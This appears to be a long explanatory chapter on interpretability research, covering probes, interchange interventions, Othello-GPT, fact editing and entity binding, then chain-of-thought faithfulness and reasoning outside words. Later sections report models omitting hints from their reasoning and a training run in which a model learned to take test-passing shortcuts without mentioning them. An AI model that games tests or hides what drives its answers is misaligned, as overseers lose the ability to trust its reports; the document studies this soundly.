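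## Testing whether a trained network uses the propositions read from it

Unlike someone who compiles a network from a program, someone who trains one doesn't know what its numbers stand for, so researchers have to propose a reading and then test it. Their two main tests correspond closely to the two conditions of Smith's hypothesis. They use a probe to check whether they can read a proposition from the network's internal activity, and an intervention to check whether changing that activity changes the network's behaviour as the reading predicts.

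### Reading a sum from two units

A tiny network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*, is enough to show how a probe works. Its two hidden units have these activations:

$$h_1 = 2(x+y) - z \qquad h_2 = -(x+y) + 2z$$

The output unit adds them, which gives *x* + *y* + *z*. For the inputs 4, 5 and 6, the hidden units have the values 12 and 3, and the output is 15. Neither unit holds 9, the sum of the first two numbers, but an observer can get it from a weighted sum of both:

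$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 12 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3 = 9$$

The same two weights give *x* + *y* for any inputs. This is a linear probe. For a proposition that is either true or false, researchers usually write it as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights, one for each activation, and *b* is a constant. The function *σ* maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so that *p* is the probe's estimate of the probability that the proposition is true. The researcher runs the network on many inputs for which she knows whether the proposition is true and adjusts *w* and *b* until the estimates are right. She then tests the probe on new inputs. The network's own weights stay fixed. Geometrically, *w* is a direction in the space of possible activations, and the probe measures how far the network's state lies along it.

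An accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. Suppose an engineer adds a third hidden unit whose activation is exactly *x* + *y*, but gives its link to the output a weight of zero. A probe could read the sum from this unit perfectly, but removing the unit would not change the network's output, just as deleting a fact written in a comment would not change what a Prolog program does.

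The probe may also compute the answer itself. If a layer holds only copies of *x*, *y* and *z*, a linear probe can still add *x* and *y*. A probe that is itself a network can compute much more. Researchers therefore try the same probe on a network with random weights, or train it on meaningless labels to see how much it can memorise. These controls help show whether the network computed the answer, but not whether the network then used it.

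### Moving a state from one run to another

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network uses the propositions read from it. The researcher writes a simple program that might explain what the network does, and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each intermediate value in the program. If she is right, changing one of those parts should affect the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding value affects the program's output.

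For the network that adds, the program might first compute *S* = *x* + *y* and then compute *S* + *z*. The usual way to test such a program is an interchange intervention, which takes a value from one run and puts it into another:

1. Run the network on 1, 2, 3. The output is 6.
2. Run it on 4, 5, 6. The output is 15, and *S* should be 9.
3. Run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the state thought to hold *S* with the corresponding state from the second run.

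If the program is right, the output will now be 9 + 3 = 12. Neither ordinary run gives 12, so a network that outputs 12 can't have copied a finished answer.

Moving a single hidden unit doesn't work here. In the first run both units have the value 3, and in the second they have the values 12 and 3. Moving *h*<sub>1</sub> gives 12 + 3 = 15, and moving *h*<sub>2</sub> gives 3 + 3 = 6. The researcher has to translate the two activations into *S* and *z*, change *S* from 3 to 9, and translate back:

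$$h_1 = 2\times 9 - 3 = 15 \qquad h_2 = -9 + 2\times 3 = -3 \qquad 15 + (-3) = 12$$

One success isn't enough, and these inputs are a poor choice. Each number in the second run is three more than the corresponding number in the first, so moving the sum of any two adds six to the output. A network that began by adding *y* and *z* would also give 12, from 1 + 5 + 6. With 4, 7, 9 as the second run, moving *x* + *y* gives 14 and moving *y* + *z* gives 17, so the test can distinguish the two programs.

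Researchers run many such pairs and report the share on which the network and the program agree after the swap. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) and most other work in the field call this share interchange intervention accuracy. To find the translation, researchers often use distributed alignment search. It keeps the network's weights fixed and learns a rotation of the activations (a change of axes that preserves distances) so that swaps along the new axes produce the program's answers. The search therefore optimises the score that researchers later cite as evidence, though they calculate the final score on new pairs.

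An early success involved a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. The obvious program compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a trained network in which no set of units corresponded to these intermediate comparisons, but a rotated set of axes did.

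Geiger and colleagues give three criteria for saying that such a state represents something. The state must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to misrepresent the thing. The last criterion fits Smith's requirement of propositions, which can be false. If two faces match and a researcher sets the relevant state to "different", the network gives the wrong answer because that state now represents the faces as different.

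### The board inside a game-playing network

*Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) had already reported that linear probes of the internal states of two language models, BART and T5, could read the current properties of things in a text, and that changing those states had predictable effects on what the models wrote. The best-known experiment of this kind used a board game.

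In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a legal move has to trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without any picture of the board. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022) they reported that probes with a hidden layer could recover the state of each square from the network's activity, while linear probes did badly. When they altered the activity to match a different board, the predicted moves changed to suit that board, even though the list of earlier moves was the same.

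The linear probes failed because of how the squares were labelled. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network records each square as mine, yours or empty, relative to the player whose turn it is, rather than as black, white or empty. A black disc is "mine" on odd turns and "yours" on even turns, so getting from "mine" to "black" requires combining the square with the turn, which no single weighted sum can do. With the relative labels, linear probes were highly accurate by the fourth layer on a test set of 1,000 games. Moving the network's activity along a probe's direction also changed which moves it predicted.

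Later studies extended the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) used a probe that maps 512 activations to three scores for each of the 64 squares, and found that it worked even on a network with one layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported more direct evidence that they learn the layout of the board.

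A statement such as "this square has one of my discs" therefore meets both of Smith's conditions in Othello-GPT, and it matters for the only task the network performs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the research as showing that the network first updates the board and then uses it to find legal moves. But the researchers had big advantages, because the game has a small and exact set of facts and they knew in advance what to look for. Even so, they first tried a reading that most people would find natural, and it used the wrong vocabulary.

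### Changing where the Eiffel Tower is

Othello-GPT represents the board only while it processes a game, but a language model must keep the information that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris from one conversation to the next, so that information has to be in its weights. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method for changing a single fact stored in the weights.

They first looked for the place where the fact had its effect. They added noise to the name of the subject until GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, no longer gave the right answer, and then restored the original activity in one place at a time. Restoring the output of the feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last word of the name, did much to bring the answer back. Meng and colleagues treated a weight matrix there as a memory that turns a pattern for the subject, *k*, into a pattern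 for what the model associates with it, *v*. To make *k* produce a new pattern, *v*\*, they changed the matrix *W* as follows:

$$W' = W + \frac{(v^* - Wk)\,u^{\mathsf T}}{u^{\mathsf T}k}$$

The list of numbers *u* is a version of *k* that the method adjusts to limit damage to other subjects.

The two-weight network for brightness works as a miniature example. Its weights are 6 and 4, snow has the pattern (1, 1) and coal has the pattern (1, −1). To lower snow's brightness from 10 to 8, let *u* be snow's own pattern. The formula then subtracts 1 from each weight:

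$$5\times 1 + 3\times 1 = 8 \qquad 5\times 1 + 3\times(-1) = 2$$

The answer for coal is still 2. In a large model, the patterns for different subjects overlap, so an edit is rarely this clean.

After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model also gave the new location when the question was reworded. But edits didn't reliably change the model's answers about other facts that follow from the new one. In 2023, Roi Cohen and colleagues tested 5,000 edits for this. For example, if an edit makes Jack Depp the son of Johnny Depp, the model should also identify him as Lily-Rose Depp's brother. The editing methods often failed to make such changes, and putting the new fact in the prompt worked better. Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found the same weakness with questions that take several steps to answer. After an edit, a model could correctly name the new British prime minister but still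 name the wrong person as the prime minister's spouse.

In this respect an edited language model is more like the specialised version of the Prolog program, which has "green" in four separate lines, than the original, which has one sentence about vegetation. The model may store some consequences separately, or it may look up the second fact in a part of the network that the edit doesn't affect.

A successful edit is also weak evidence of where the fact was stored. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that locating a fact with this kind of tracing did little to predict which layers were best to edit. An engineer can override an answer by changing a part of the network that had little to do with producing it. Editing therefore shows that a change to the weights can cause the answer "Rome", but not that one part of the original network encoded the proposition that the tower was in Paris.

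### Reading who lives where

Texts about people are a harder test than Othello, because the model has to keep track of which facts belong to whom. If a text says that Alice lives in Laos and Bob lives in Peru, a model that stored only the four names could not determine where Alice lives. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt proposed that the model gives "Alice" and "Laos" one shared tag and "Bob" and "Peru" another, and that it answers a question about Alice by finding the country with her tag.

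In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) turned this into a way of reading whole propositions. They treat the activity at a name or country as the sum of a part for the word and a part for the tag:

$$Z_{\text{Alice}} = f(\text{Alice}) + b_0 \qquad Z_{\text{Laos}} = g(\text{Laos}) + b'_0$$

Separate linear probes detect names, countries, foods and occupations. Each probe has one direction for every word on its list and outputs the best match, or nothing if every match is too weak. A measure of similarity between tags then determines which name goes with which country, producing a proposition such as LivesIn(Alice, Laos).

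To find the tags, Feng and colleagues first erased the difference between them by moving both to their midpoint, so that the model's answers about who lived where were no better than chance. They then calculated which small changes to the activity would make the right answer more likely. This identified about 50 of the model's 5,120 dimensions. When they swapped two people's activity in those dimensions alone, the model gave each person's country as the other's. The swap also worked in texts about three people, although they had found the dimensions using texts about only two. The tags therefore affect the model's answers as well as being readable.

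The model was Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2. Each test text contained six facts about two people. Feng and colleagues trained the probes on simple sentences and tested them on new simple sentences, on short stories, and on Spanish translations of the stories. In some tests, they began the prompt with an instruction to give the opposite answer. In another, they first trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each method got all six facts right.

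| Text | Probes | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 97 | 100 |
| Stories | 55 | 93 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 40 |
| Simple sentences, with "answer the opposite" | 98 | 7 |
| Stories, with "answer the opposite" | 55 | 4 |
| Spanish stories, with "answer the opposite" | 24 | 6 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 9 | 0 |

Requiring all six facts understates the probes' accuracy. On the stories, the overlap between the propositions they found and the true ones was 90%.

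Feng and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a text faithfully and still answer unfaithfully. This would be useful for monitoring, but it complicates the second condition, since the propositions don't match the behaviour. The model could still be using the propositions, because deliberately avoiding the right answer requires information about which answer is right. Alternatively, the instruction could stop the model from using them. The swaps were done on ordinary texts, so they don't settle this. Repeating them with the instruction in place would help, because if the model uses the propositions to avoid the right answer, a swap should change which answer it avoids.

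The method's vocabulary is also limited to lists of 14 to 60 words per category, which the researchers supplied. With three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second from the third. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) later found that tags are only part of the mechanism. It studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion weights on ten tasks, and found that positional information works well near the beginning and end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. The models also find an item through the word that goes with it, or through a direct pointer to the item itself.

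### Boxes whose contents change

In Feng and colleagues' texts, people never move house. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models on facts that change in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave models texts about seven boxes. Each text described what was in every box, listed objects that someone then put in, removed or moved, and ended by asking about one box. A Prolog programmer would probably keep an up-to-date list of each box's contents, and the obvious guess is that a language model does too.

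Tang and colleagues tested this guess with two sets of probes on CodeLlama-13B, applied to the last word before the answer. The first set predicted which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the text, these probes were right less than 30% of the time, against about 12% for guessing. The second set predicted only whether an object was in the box that the question was about, and these probes were right nearly 90% of the time, against about 50% for guessing. The model apparently collects the relevant facts when it reaches the question instead of keeping track of all the boxes. It also doesn't work through the changes to the box in question one by one in successive layers.

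The model also handles removal oddly. If the text describes someone removing the jar from Box 2, the model marks "jar" as a word not to output, without tying the mark to Box 2. This should cause mistakes whenever "jar" is the right answer for another reason. Tang and colleagues used the mechanism to predict several kinds of failure, found them in the model's answers, and partly corrected them by cancelling the mark.

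The probes found no set of propositions about what was in each box, although an observer who saw only the model's right answers would naturally say that it knew. The mechanism that Tang and colleagues describe explains the model's errors better than such propositions would. A failed probe can't prove that information is absent, since the model might store it in a form that no linear probe can read, but successful predictions of new errors are good evidence for the mechanism.

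### Words that play a role

Symbolic programs also use variables. The X in the Prolog rule about inherited colours, for example, can stand for anything. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for variables in Llama3-70B, a language model with 70 billion weights.

The model saw two examples of a pattern and had to complete a third. Given "cat dog cat", "sun cup sun" and "pen hat", it should answer "pen", because the rule is ABA. Under the other rule, ABB, the third word repeats the second. The model got 95% right, and familiar word combinations were no help because the researchers chose the words at random.

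Yang and colleagues propose that the model does this in three stages, each with its own attention heads, the components that move information between words. Heads in the early layers replace each word with its role, A or B. Heads in the middle layers predict which role comes next. Heads in the later layers look up the word with that role.

Yang and colleagues tested the roles with a pair of inputs. The text above follows ABA and its answer is "pen". A second text, "dog cat cat", "cup sun sun", "hat pen", follows ABB, and its answer is also "pen". If the activity moved from the second text to the first carried only the word, the answer should remain "pen". If it carried the role B, the answer should change to "hat", which is not the right answer to either text. In the early and middle layers, moving the activity of particular heads shifted the model's output towards the word expected if the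 activity carried the role. They also switched heads off. The probability of the right answer fell quickly to zero when they removed the heads with the largest effects, but they had to remove almost all of a set of control heads to do as much damage.

This is unusually good evidence for Smith's second condition, because it shows that the parts can change the behaviour and that the behaviour requires them. However, the parts don't work exactly like Prolog variables, because the heads' activity mostly reflected roles but also kept some information about the particular words. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could explain why language models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others.

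The roles might also be more specific to this kind of puzzle than the word "abstract" implies. The heads that predict the next role were largely the same ones that produce "function vectors", which are internal summaries of a task (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82). *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that function vectors can change a model's behaviour even when they differ between input formats.

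Networks can acquire such mechanisms from training alone. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports on networks trained from scratch on a similar task. When the task had few words and few rules, the networks first relied on simple statistics and developed symbolic mechanisms only after much more training. The network's design didn't determine whether the mechanisms appeared.

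### A map that can match anything

All these tests depend on a map from the network's activity to the values in a program. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be as complicated as one likes, almost any network matches almost any program for the same task. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
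- Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
- At every layer, some pattern of activity would lead to each possible output.
- The steps of the program fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The theorem relies on each input producing a distinct pattern. A complicated enough map can then recover the input from the pattern and compute any intermediate value in the program. To carry out a swap, the map finds a pattern that leads to the output the program would give. The test succeeds because the map itself carries out the program's computation.

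The tiny network that adds doesn't satisfy the second assumption. Its hidden units have the same values for the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 0, 3, 3, so no map could recover the first number from them. Large language models are different. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep all their inputs distinct if their numbers have unlimited precision.

Researchers can also find such maps in practice. On the puzzle about matching pairs, rotations worked less well in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers, which might suggest that the comparisons happen early on. But a more complicated map gave nearly perfect results in every layer, and the most complicated map still reached more than 80% in untrained networks with random weights.

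Another experiment used sentences in which Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The program's one intermediate value records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues matched the program to Pythia language models with between 31 and 410 million weights. They matched it perfectly to models with random weights, and could also match it to trained models too small to do the task. The fifth assumption therefore isn't always necessary in practice.

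By this standard, the second condition of Smith's hypothesis would rule out almost nothing. A researcher could match an untrained network to a program that uses the proposition "the names are in the order ABBA", intervene on the matching state, and get exactly the predicted change.

### What counts as a natural reading

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. Apart from convenience, the reason is that each layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's activity, so the next layer can compute in one step whatever a linear probe can read. In the experiment with the mango, linear maps succeeded roughly to the extent that the model had learned the task. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't turn it into a formal argument. Some networks also store information non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues cite small networks that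 record the order of symbols in the size of their activations, though they knew of no such example in a large language model.

Linear maps can also mislead. Suppose a network looks up the total of three numbers in a memorised table and separately keeps a copy of the third number. An observer can define "the sum of the first two" as the total minus the third number. In the run on 4, 5, 6, this gives 15 − 6 = 9. To move this 9 into the run on 1, 2, 3, she sets the total to 9 + 3, and the network outputs 12. Every such swap will succeed, although the network never added the first two numbers. Geiger and colleagues discuss a similar circuit for the puzzle about pairs.

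Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found a related problem in real language models. They begin with an imaginary one that has an extra unit for the gender of a sentence's subject, with no links to anything later. Another direction in the model's activity makes the next verb singular or plural. Suppose "the man" gives the values (−2, −1) and "the woman" gives (2, −1), where the first number is gender and a negative second number means a singular verb. A researcher who moves only the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from the woman's run to the man's changes both numbers by 2:

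$$(-2,\,-1) + (2,\,2) = (0,\,1)$$

The verb becomes plural because the intervention connected the subject's gender to the choice between "is" and "are", although it looks as though the model already used gender to make that choice. Sutter and colleagues trained linear maps that produced the same illusion in Pythia-1b, even though that model correctly uses a singular verb when the subject is a woman.

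Their other example, which researchers had taken seriously, is carrying in addition. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a one into the tens column. Sutter and colleagues found a state in Llama-3.1-8B that seemed to record whether to carry. Replacing it with the state from a sum without a carry changed the answer from 91 to 81, as the program predicts. But the direction that distinguished sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The researchers could also link the carry to changes in the answer other than ten, which makes no sense in addition. When they removed both directions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so this isn't conclusive, but the state probably plays little part in ordinary addition.

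Smith's wording handles this case better than the standard swap does, because it requires the parts to play a role that is both causal and *essential*. The supposed carry state is causal only when a researcher interferes with it. Removing a part and replacing its value are separate tests, and both are necessary.

Geiger and colleagues reply to the theorem differently. They accept that a network implements a program even when the map is very complicated, because the map does let a researcher control the network. But they deny that every implementation is a good explanation. A good explanation should predict what the system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle about pairs by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, she should also solve it with arrows in place of faces. The network with the memorised table would fail this kind of test on numbers that weren't in the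 table.

Generalisation also separates some good maps from bad ones in practice. Sutter and colleagues' complicated map for the mango sentences did badly on names that it hadn't seen in training. But they found that such maps often work on new examples of a familiar kind, so the test has to include inputs that differ substantially from those in training.

This gives a more definite meaning to "naturally" in Smith's first condition, which could otherwise be read as a vague appeal to what people find obvious. The theorem shows that the hypothesis needs some such restriction, because almost any network would qualify without it. Linearity is a useful first approximation, but it is too permissive for the carry and may be too strict elsewhere. A better standard would require a reading to be simple enough that the map isn't doing the computation, to hold for unfamiliar inputs, and to pick out parts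 that the network needs.

### How much of the behaviour these propositions explain

By that standard, the evidence is strong for some propositions and weak for others.

| Proposition | Model | Can researchers read it? | Does it drive behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| This square has one of my discs | Othello-GPT | yes | yes, in predicting legal moves |
| Greg lives in Peru | Tulu-2-13b | usually, in short texts about two people | yes, in answers to direct questions |
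| This word has role A | Llama3-70B | approximately | yes, and the model needs the parts involved |
| The ones column carries | Llama-3.1-8B | yes | probably not in normal use |
| The jar is in Box 2, when the question is about Box 5 | CodeLlama-13B | mostly not | no sign of it |

The first three are good examples of what the shorter version of Smith's hypothesis describes, and nobody designed the networks to contain them. They show that not everything in a trained network is opaque. They also answer part of the challenge from the 1990 network that stored sixteen propositions, by showing that distributed activity can have separate parts with separate effects.

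But each result explains only a small part of what its model does, except in Othello-GPT, which has only one task. A language model that can answer a question about where Greg lives can also summarise, translate or continue the story, but the swaps tested only answers to direct questions. Researchers also chose the propositions in advance, so nobody knows what share of a model's behaviour depends on states that people could read in this way.

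The propositions that do best in these tests are also about the current input, such as a game in progress or a paragraph about two people. Smith's own example was the knowledge that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, which a system keeps and uses on many occasions. The closest test of that kind of knowledge is fact editing, but a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome may still give wrong answers about what follows from that change.

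## Written reasoning and formal proofs as a symbolic layer over a network

Language models also write down propositions, which people can read without a probe. Before answering a hard question, most leading models write out their working, which researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike a Prolog sentence, this text has no meaning fixed by formal logic, but readers seldom disagree about what "17 × 20 = 340" means. The working therefore seems to meet the first condition of Smith's hypothesis easily, but whether it meets the second depends on what the network does with it.

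### How a model uses its own writing

Suppose a user asks a model for 17 × 24. The network takes in the question as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. An ordinary program picks one of these tokens and adds it to the end of the text. The network then runs again on the longer text:

$$x_{t+1} \sim P_W(\,\cdot \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

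Here *W* is the network's weights, which stay the same throughout, and the *x*'s are tokens. The sign ~ means that the program draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. After a few dozen rounds, the text might include "17 × 20 = 340", "17 × 4 = 68" and "340 + 68 = 408".

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, Hashim (2026) compares a model's written reasoning to jotting down the steps of a hard maths problem. The network has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation in one run. Once the model has written an intermediate result, the next run can start from it.

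In Smith's terms, the network is the processor and the text is its structural field. In an ordinary transformer, the text is the only thing that must pass from one run to the next. Engineers save some of the network's earlier activity to avoid repeating work, but the network could recompute all of it from the text. If someone pastes unfinished reasoning into a fresh copy of the model, the copy will continue as the original would have, apart from differences due to random sampling.

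The text as a whole has a formal and causal role, since the network responds only to the text's tokens and their order. But the hypothesis is about the propositions that observers read in the text, and these might have no role. The network might compute 408 as soon as it reads the question, and later runs could get the answer from the activity at the question's last word, regardless of the text in between. The line "17 × 20 = 340" would then have no effect on the answer, like a fact copied into a Prolog comment.

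*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that imitating the steps people take to think through a problem is itself a kind of reasoning, because it can produce new information. This is plausible when the model needs an intermediate result it has written, such as 340, to reach the answer 408, but someone has to check that the model does need it.

### Planting a hint

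Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. They give the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested models with six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results, could teach models to exploit hints much more often, but the models still mentioned the hints in less than 2% of cases.

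Young ran the same kind of test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and training method and model family predicted them better than the number of weights did. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so small differences between models probably mean little.

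Many models write their working in a separate space before the answer that the user sees. In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had followed one:

| Where the hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Working only | 55.4% |
| Working and answer | 32.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
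| Neither | 11.8% |

Anyone who read only the answers would have missed most of the influence. The written working seems to reveal much more of it, but the keyword search probably overstates how much, because the keywords included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which could easily appear in long working for other reasons.

Written reasoning can also mention a cue but leave out how it affected the answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, asked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer, not just whether it mentioned the cue. In one scenario, a county board is voting on resettling Afghan refugees, and a cue indicates whether the user is liberal or conservative. The cue appeared either in the user's message or in material that a software tool had fetched, such as the user's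 emails.

All 15 models that Gema and colleagues tested stated the decision less often when the cue came through the tool, even though the wording was identical. The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning didn't reliably close it. The gap matters for models that work as agents, which get much of their information through tools.

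A model's written reasoning can be misleading even without a planted hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined answers in which models took plainly illogical steps without acknowledging them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet evaluated its own answers in a separate session, it classified a step as illogical in all 13 answers where people had confirmed such an error. The paper takes this as a sign that the strongest models are aware of their errors. But Claude also classified steps as illogical in 40 of the other 56 answers, so it may simply have been too strict.

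These results all concern whether the written reasoning is complete. If a hint changed the answer and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning is incomplete, but its sentences may still have contributed to the answer. A model might also mention a hint and follow it for reasons unrelated to having written about it. Researchers have to change the sentences to find out what effect they have.

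### Changing a step

In the multiplication example, a researcher could change "17 × 20 = 340" to "17 × 20 = 350", delete everything after it, and let the model continue. If the model relies on that line, it will add 68 to 350 and answer 418. If it answers 408, it has either corrected the mistake or ignored it.

Jia and Mu (2026) did this on a large scale with three small models in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages, using only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

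| Questions | Model's usual accuracy | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Followed it to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5 | 94.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| General knowledge | 74.8 | 41.5 | 36.3 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9 | 37.4 | 21.7 | 40.9 |

Only the last column is reliable. A language model sorted the responses, and how it divided them between ignoring the error and correcting it changed greatly with the wording of its instructions. But two human annotators agreed in every case about which responses had followed the error.

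Jia and Mu conclude that written steps constrain the answer more when the task is harder for the model. The difference might have come from the type of alteration, since the school maths questions had altered numbers and the others had altered statements. But when they altered only numbers, the rate still rose from 3.9% on school maths to 64.5% on harder arithmetic. This makes sense if the model can do easy sums in one run and needs the text only for harder ones.

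*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) raises a different objection to experiments of this kind, which is that a model may copy an answer that appears in the altered text without using the reasoning around it. Some of Jia and Mu's alterations asserted a wrong answer, but others only contradicted a premise or introduced a bad analogy. On the hard reasoning questions, all five types of alteration misled the model at fairly similar rates, between 32% and 44%, so copying probably isn't the whole explanation.

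A model may have used a written step even if it ignores an altered version of that step. If a Prolog file contains the same fact twice, deleting the first copy won't change any answers, although the interpreter had been using that copy. Similarly, a model may use the line "17 × 20 = 340" when it is present, but recompute the product from the question when the line looks wrong. The answer may also depend on the lines the model writes after the altered step, which are themselves written reasoning.

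A step's influence on the answer also depends on its position. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts steps at different points to find where their influence is greatest. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), work of this kind has found that influence vanishes about 70 to 85% of the way through the chain. The text after that point may read like reasoning towards an answer that the network has already computed.

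Researchers can also compare the text with the network's internal activity. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) reports that tracking how information changes inside a network detects unfaithful reasoning better than reading the written reasoning alone. But this check requires researchers to interpret the network, so the text no longer spares them that work.

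### Training pressure on the working

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less accurate account of what the model does. Developers often penalise models for shortcuts, such as code that passes a test without solving the problem. If they also score the written reasoning, a model may learn to leave shortcuts out of it while still taking them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this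 pressure, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the pressure caused the change.

If those signs fairly measure the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. That fall is much smaller than 61%, so the model must also have used fewer of the telltale words when it did mention a shortcut.

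Someone who read only the written reasoning would have concluded that the model was behaving better. The text was still in plain English and looked like an account of what the model was doing, but the absence of any mention of a shortcut had become much weaker evidence that the model wasn't taking one. The run also bears on Smith's requirement that the parts be *essential*. By the end, the model could take many shortcuts without mentioning them, so those sentences weren't necessary for the behaviour. They may have been necessary earlier, since training could have moved the decision from the text into the network's internal activity.

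Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful even without pressure on the text. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while answer accuracy held up. Such training doesn't directly reward accurate reasoning.

### Reasoning without words

Choosing a token discards most of what the network has computed. Tulu-2-13b, the model whose internal state Feng and colleagues decoded to find who lived where, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 15 bits of information. Its internal state at a single position consists of 5,120 numbers, or 81,920 bits at 16 bits each, though many of those bits are probably of no use.

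Engineers can therefore let a model pass a list of numbers from one step to the next instead of a word. Researchers call this kind of reasoning "neuralese". It should be more efficient, and it might let a model keep several possibilities open. For example, a model that is unsure whether a sum is 340 or 350 has to choose one when it writes the answer down, whereas a list of numbers can partly represent both.

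The drawback is that observers can no longer read the intermediate steps. They would have to train a probe and test its readings with interventions, as they do for any other internal state. The model may also lose a way of correcting small errors. Writing a word removes them because a word is an exact symbol, much as Loom's last layer does. Without that correction, a list of numbers can drift a little at every step.

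A less drastic option is recurrent depth, which sends the text through some of the network's layers several times before the model chooses the next token. The model still writes in words, but it can do more computation between them. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its model Astra. Kahn (2026) explains in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the technique reduces the computing power each prompt needs, but leaves part of the reasoning outside natural language.

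OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim takes this to mean that Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning, because GPT-4 could do little in a single step. Several of the critics Kahn quotes were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

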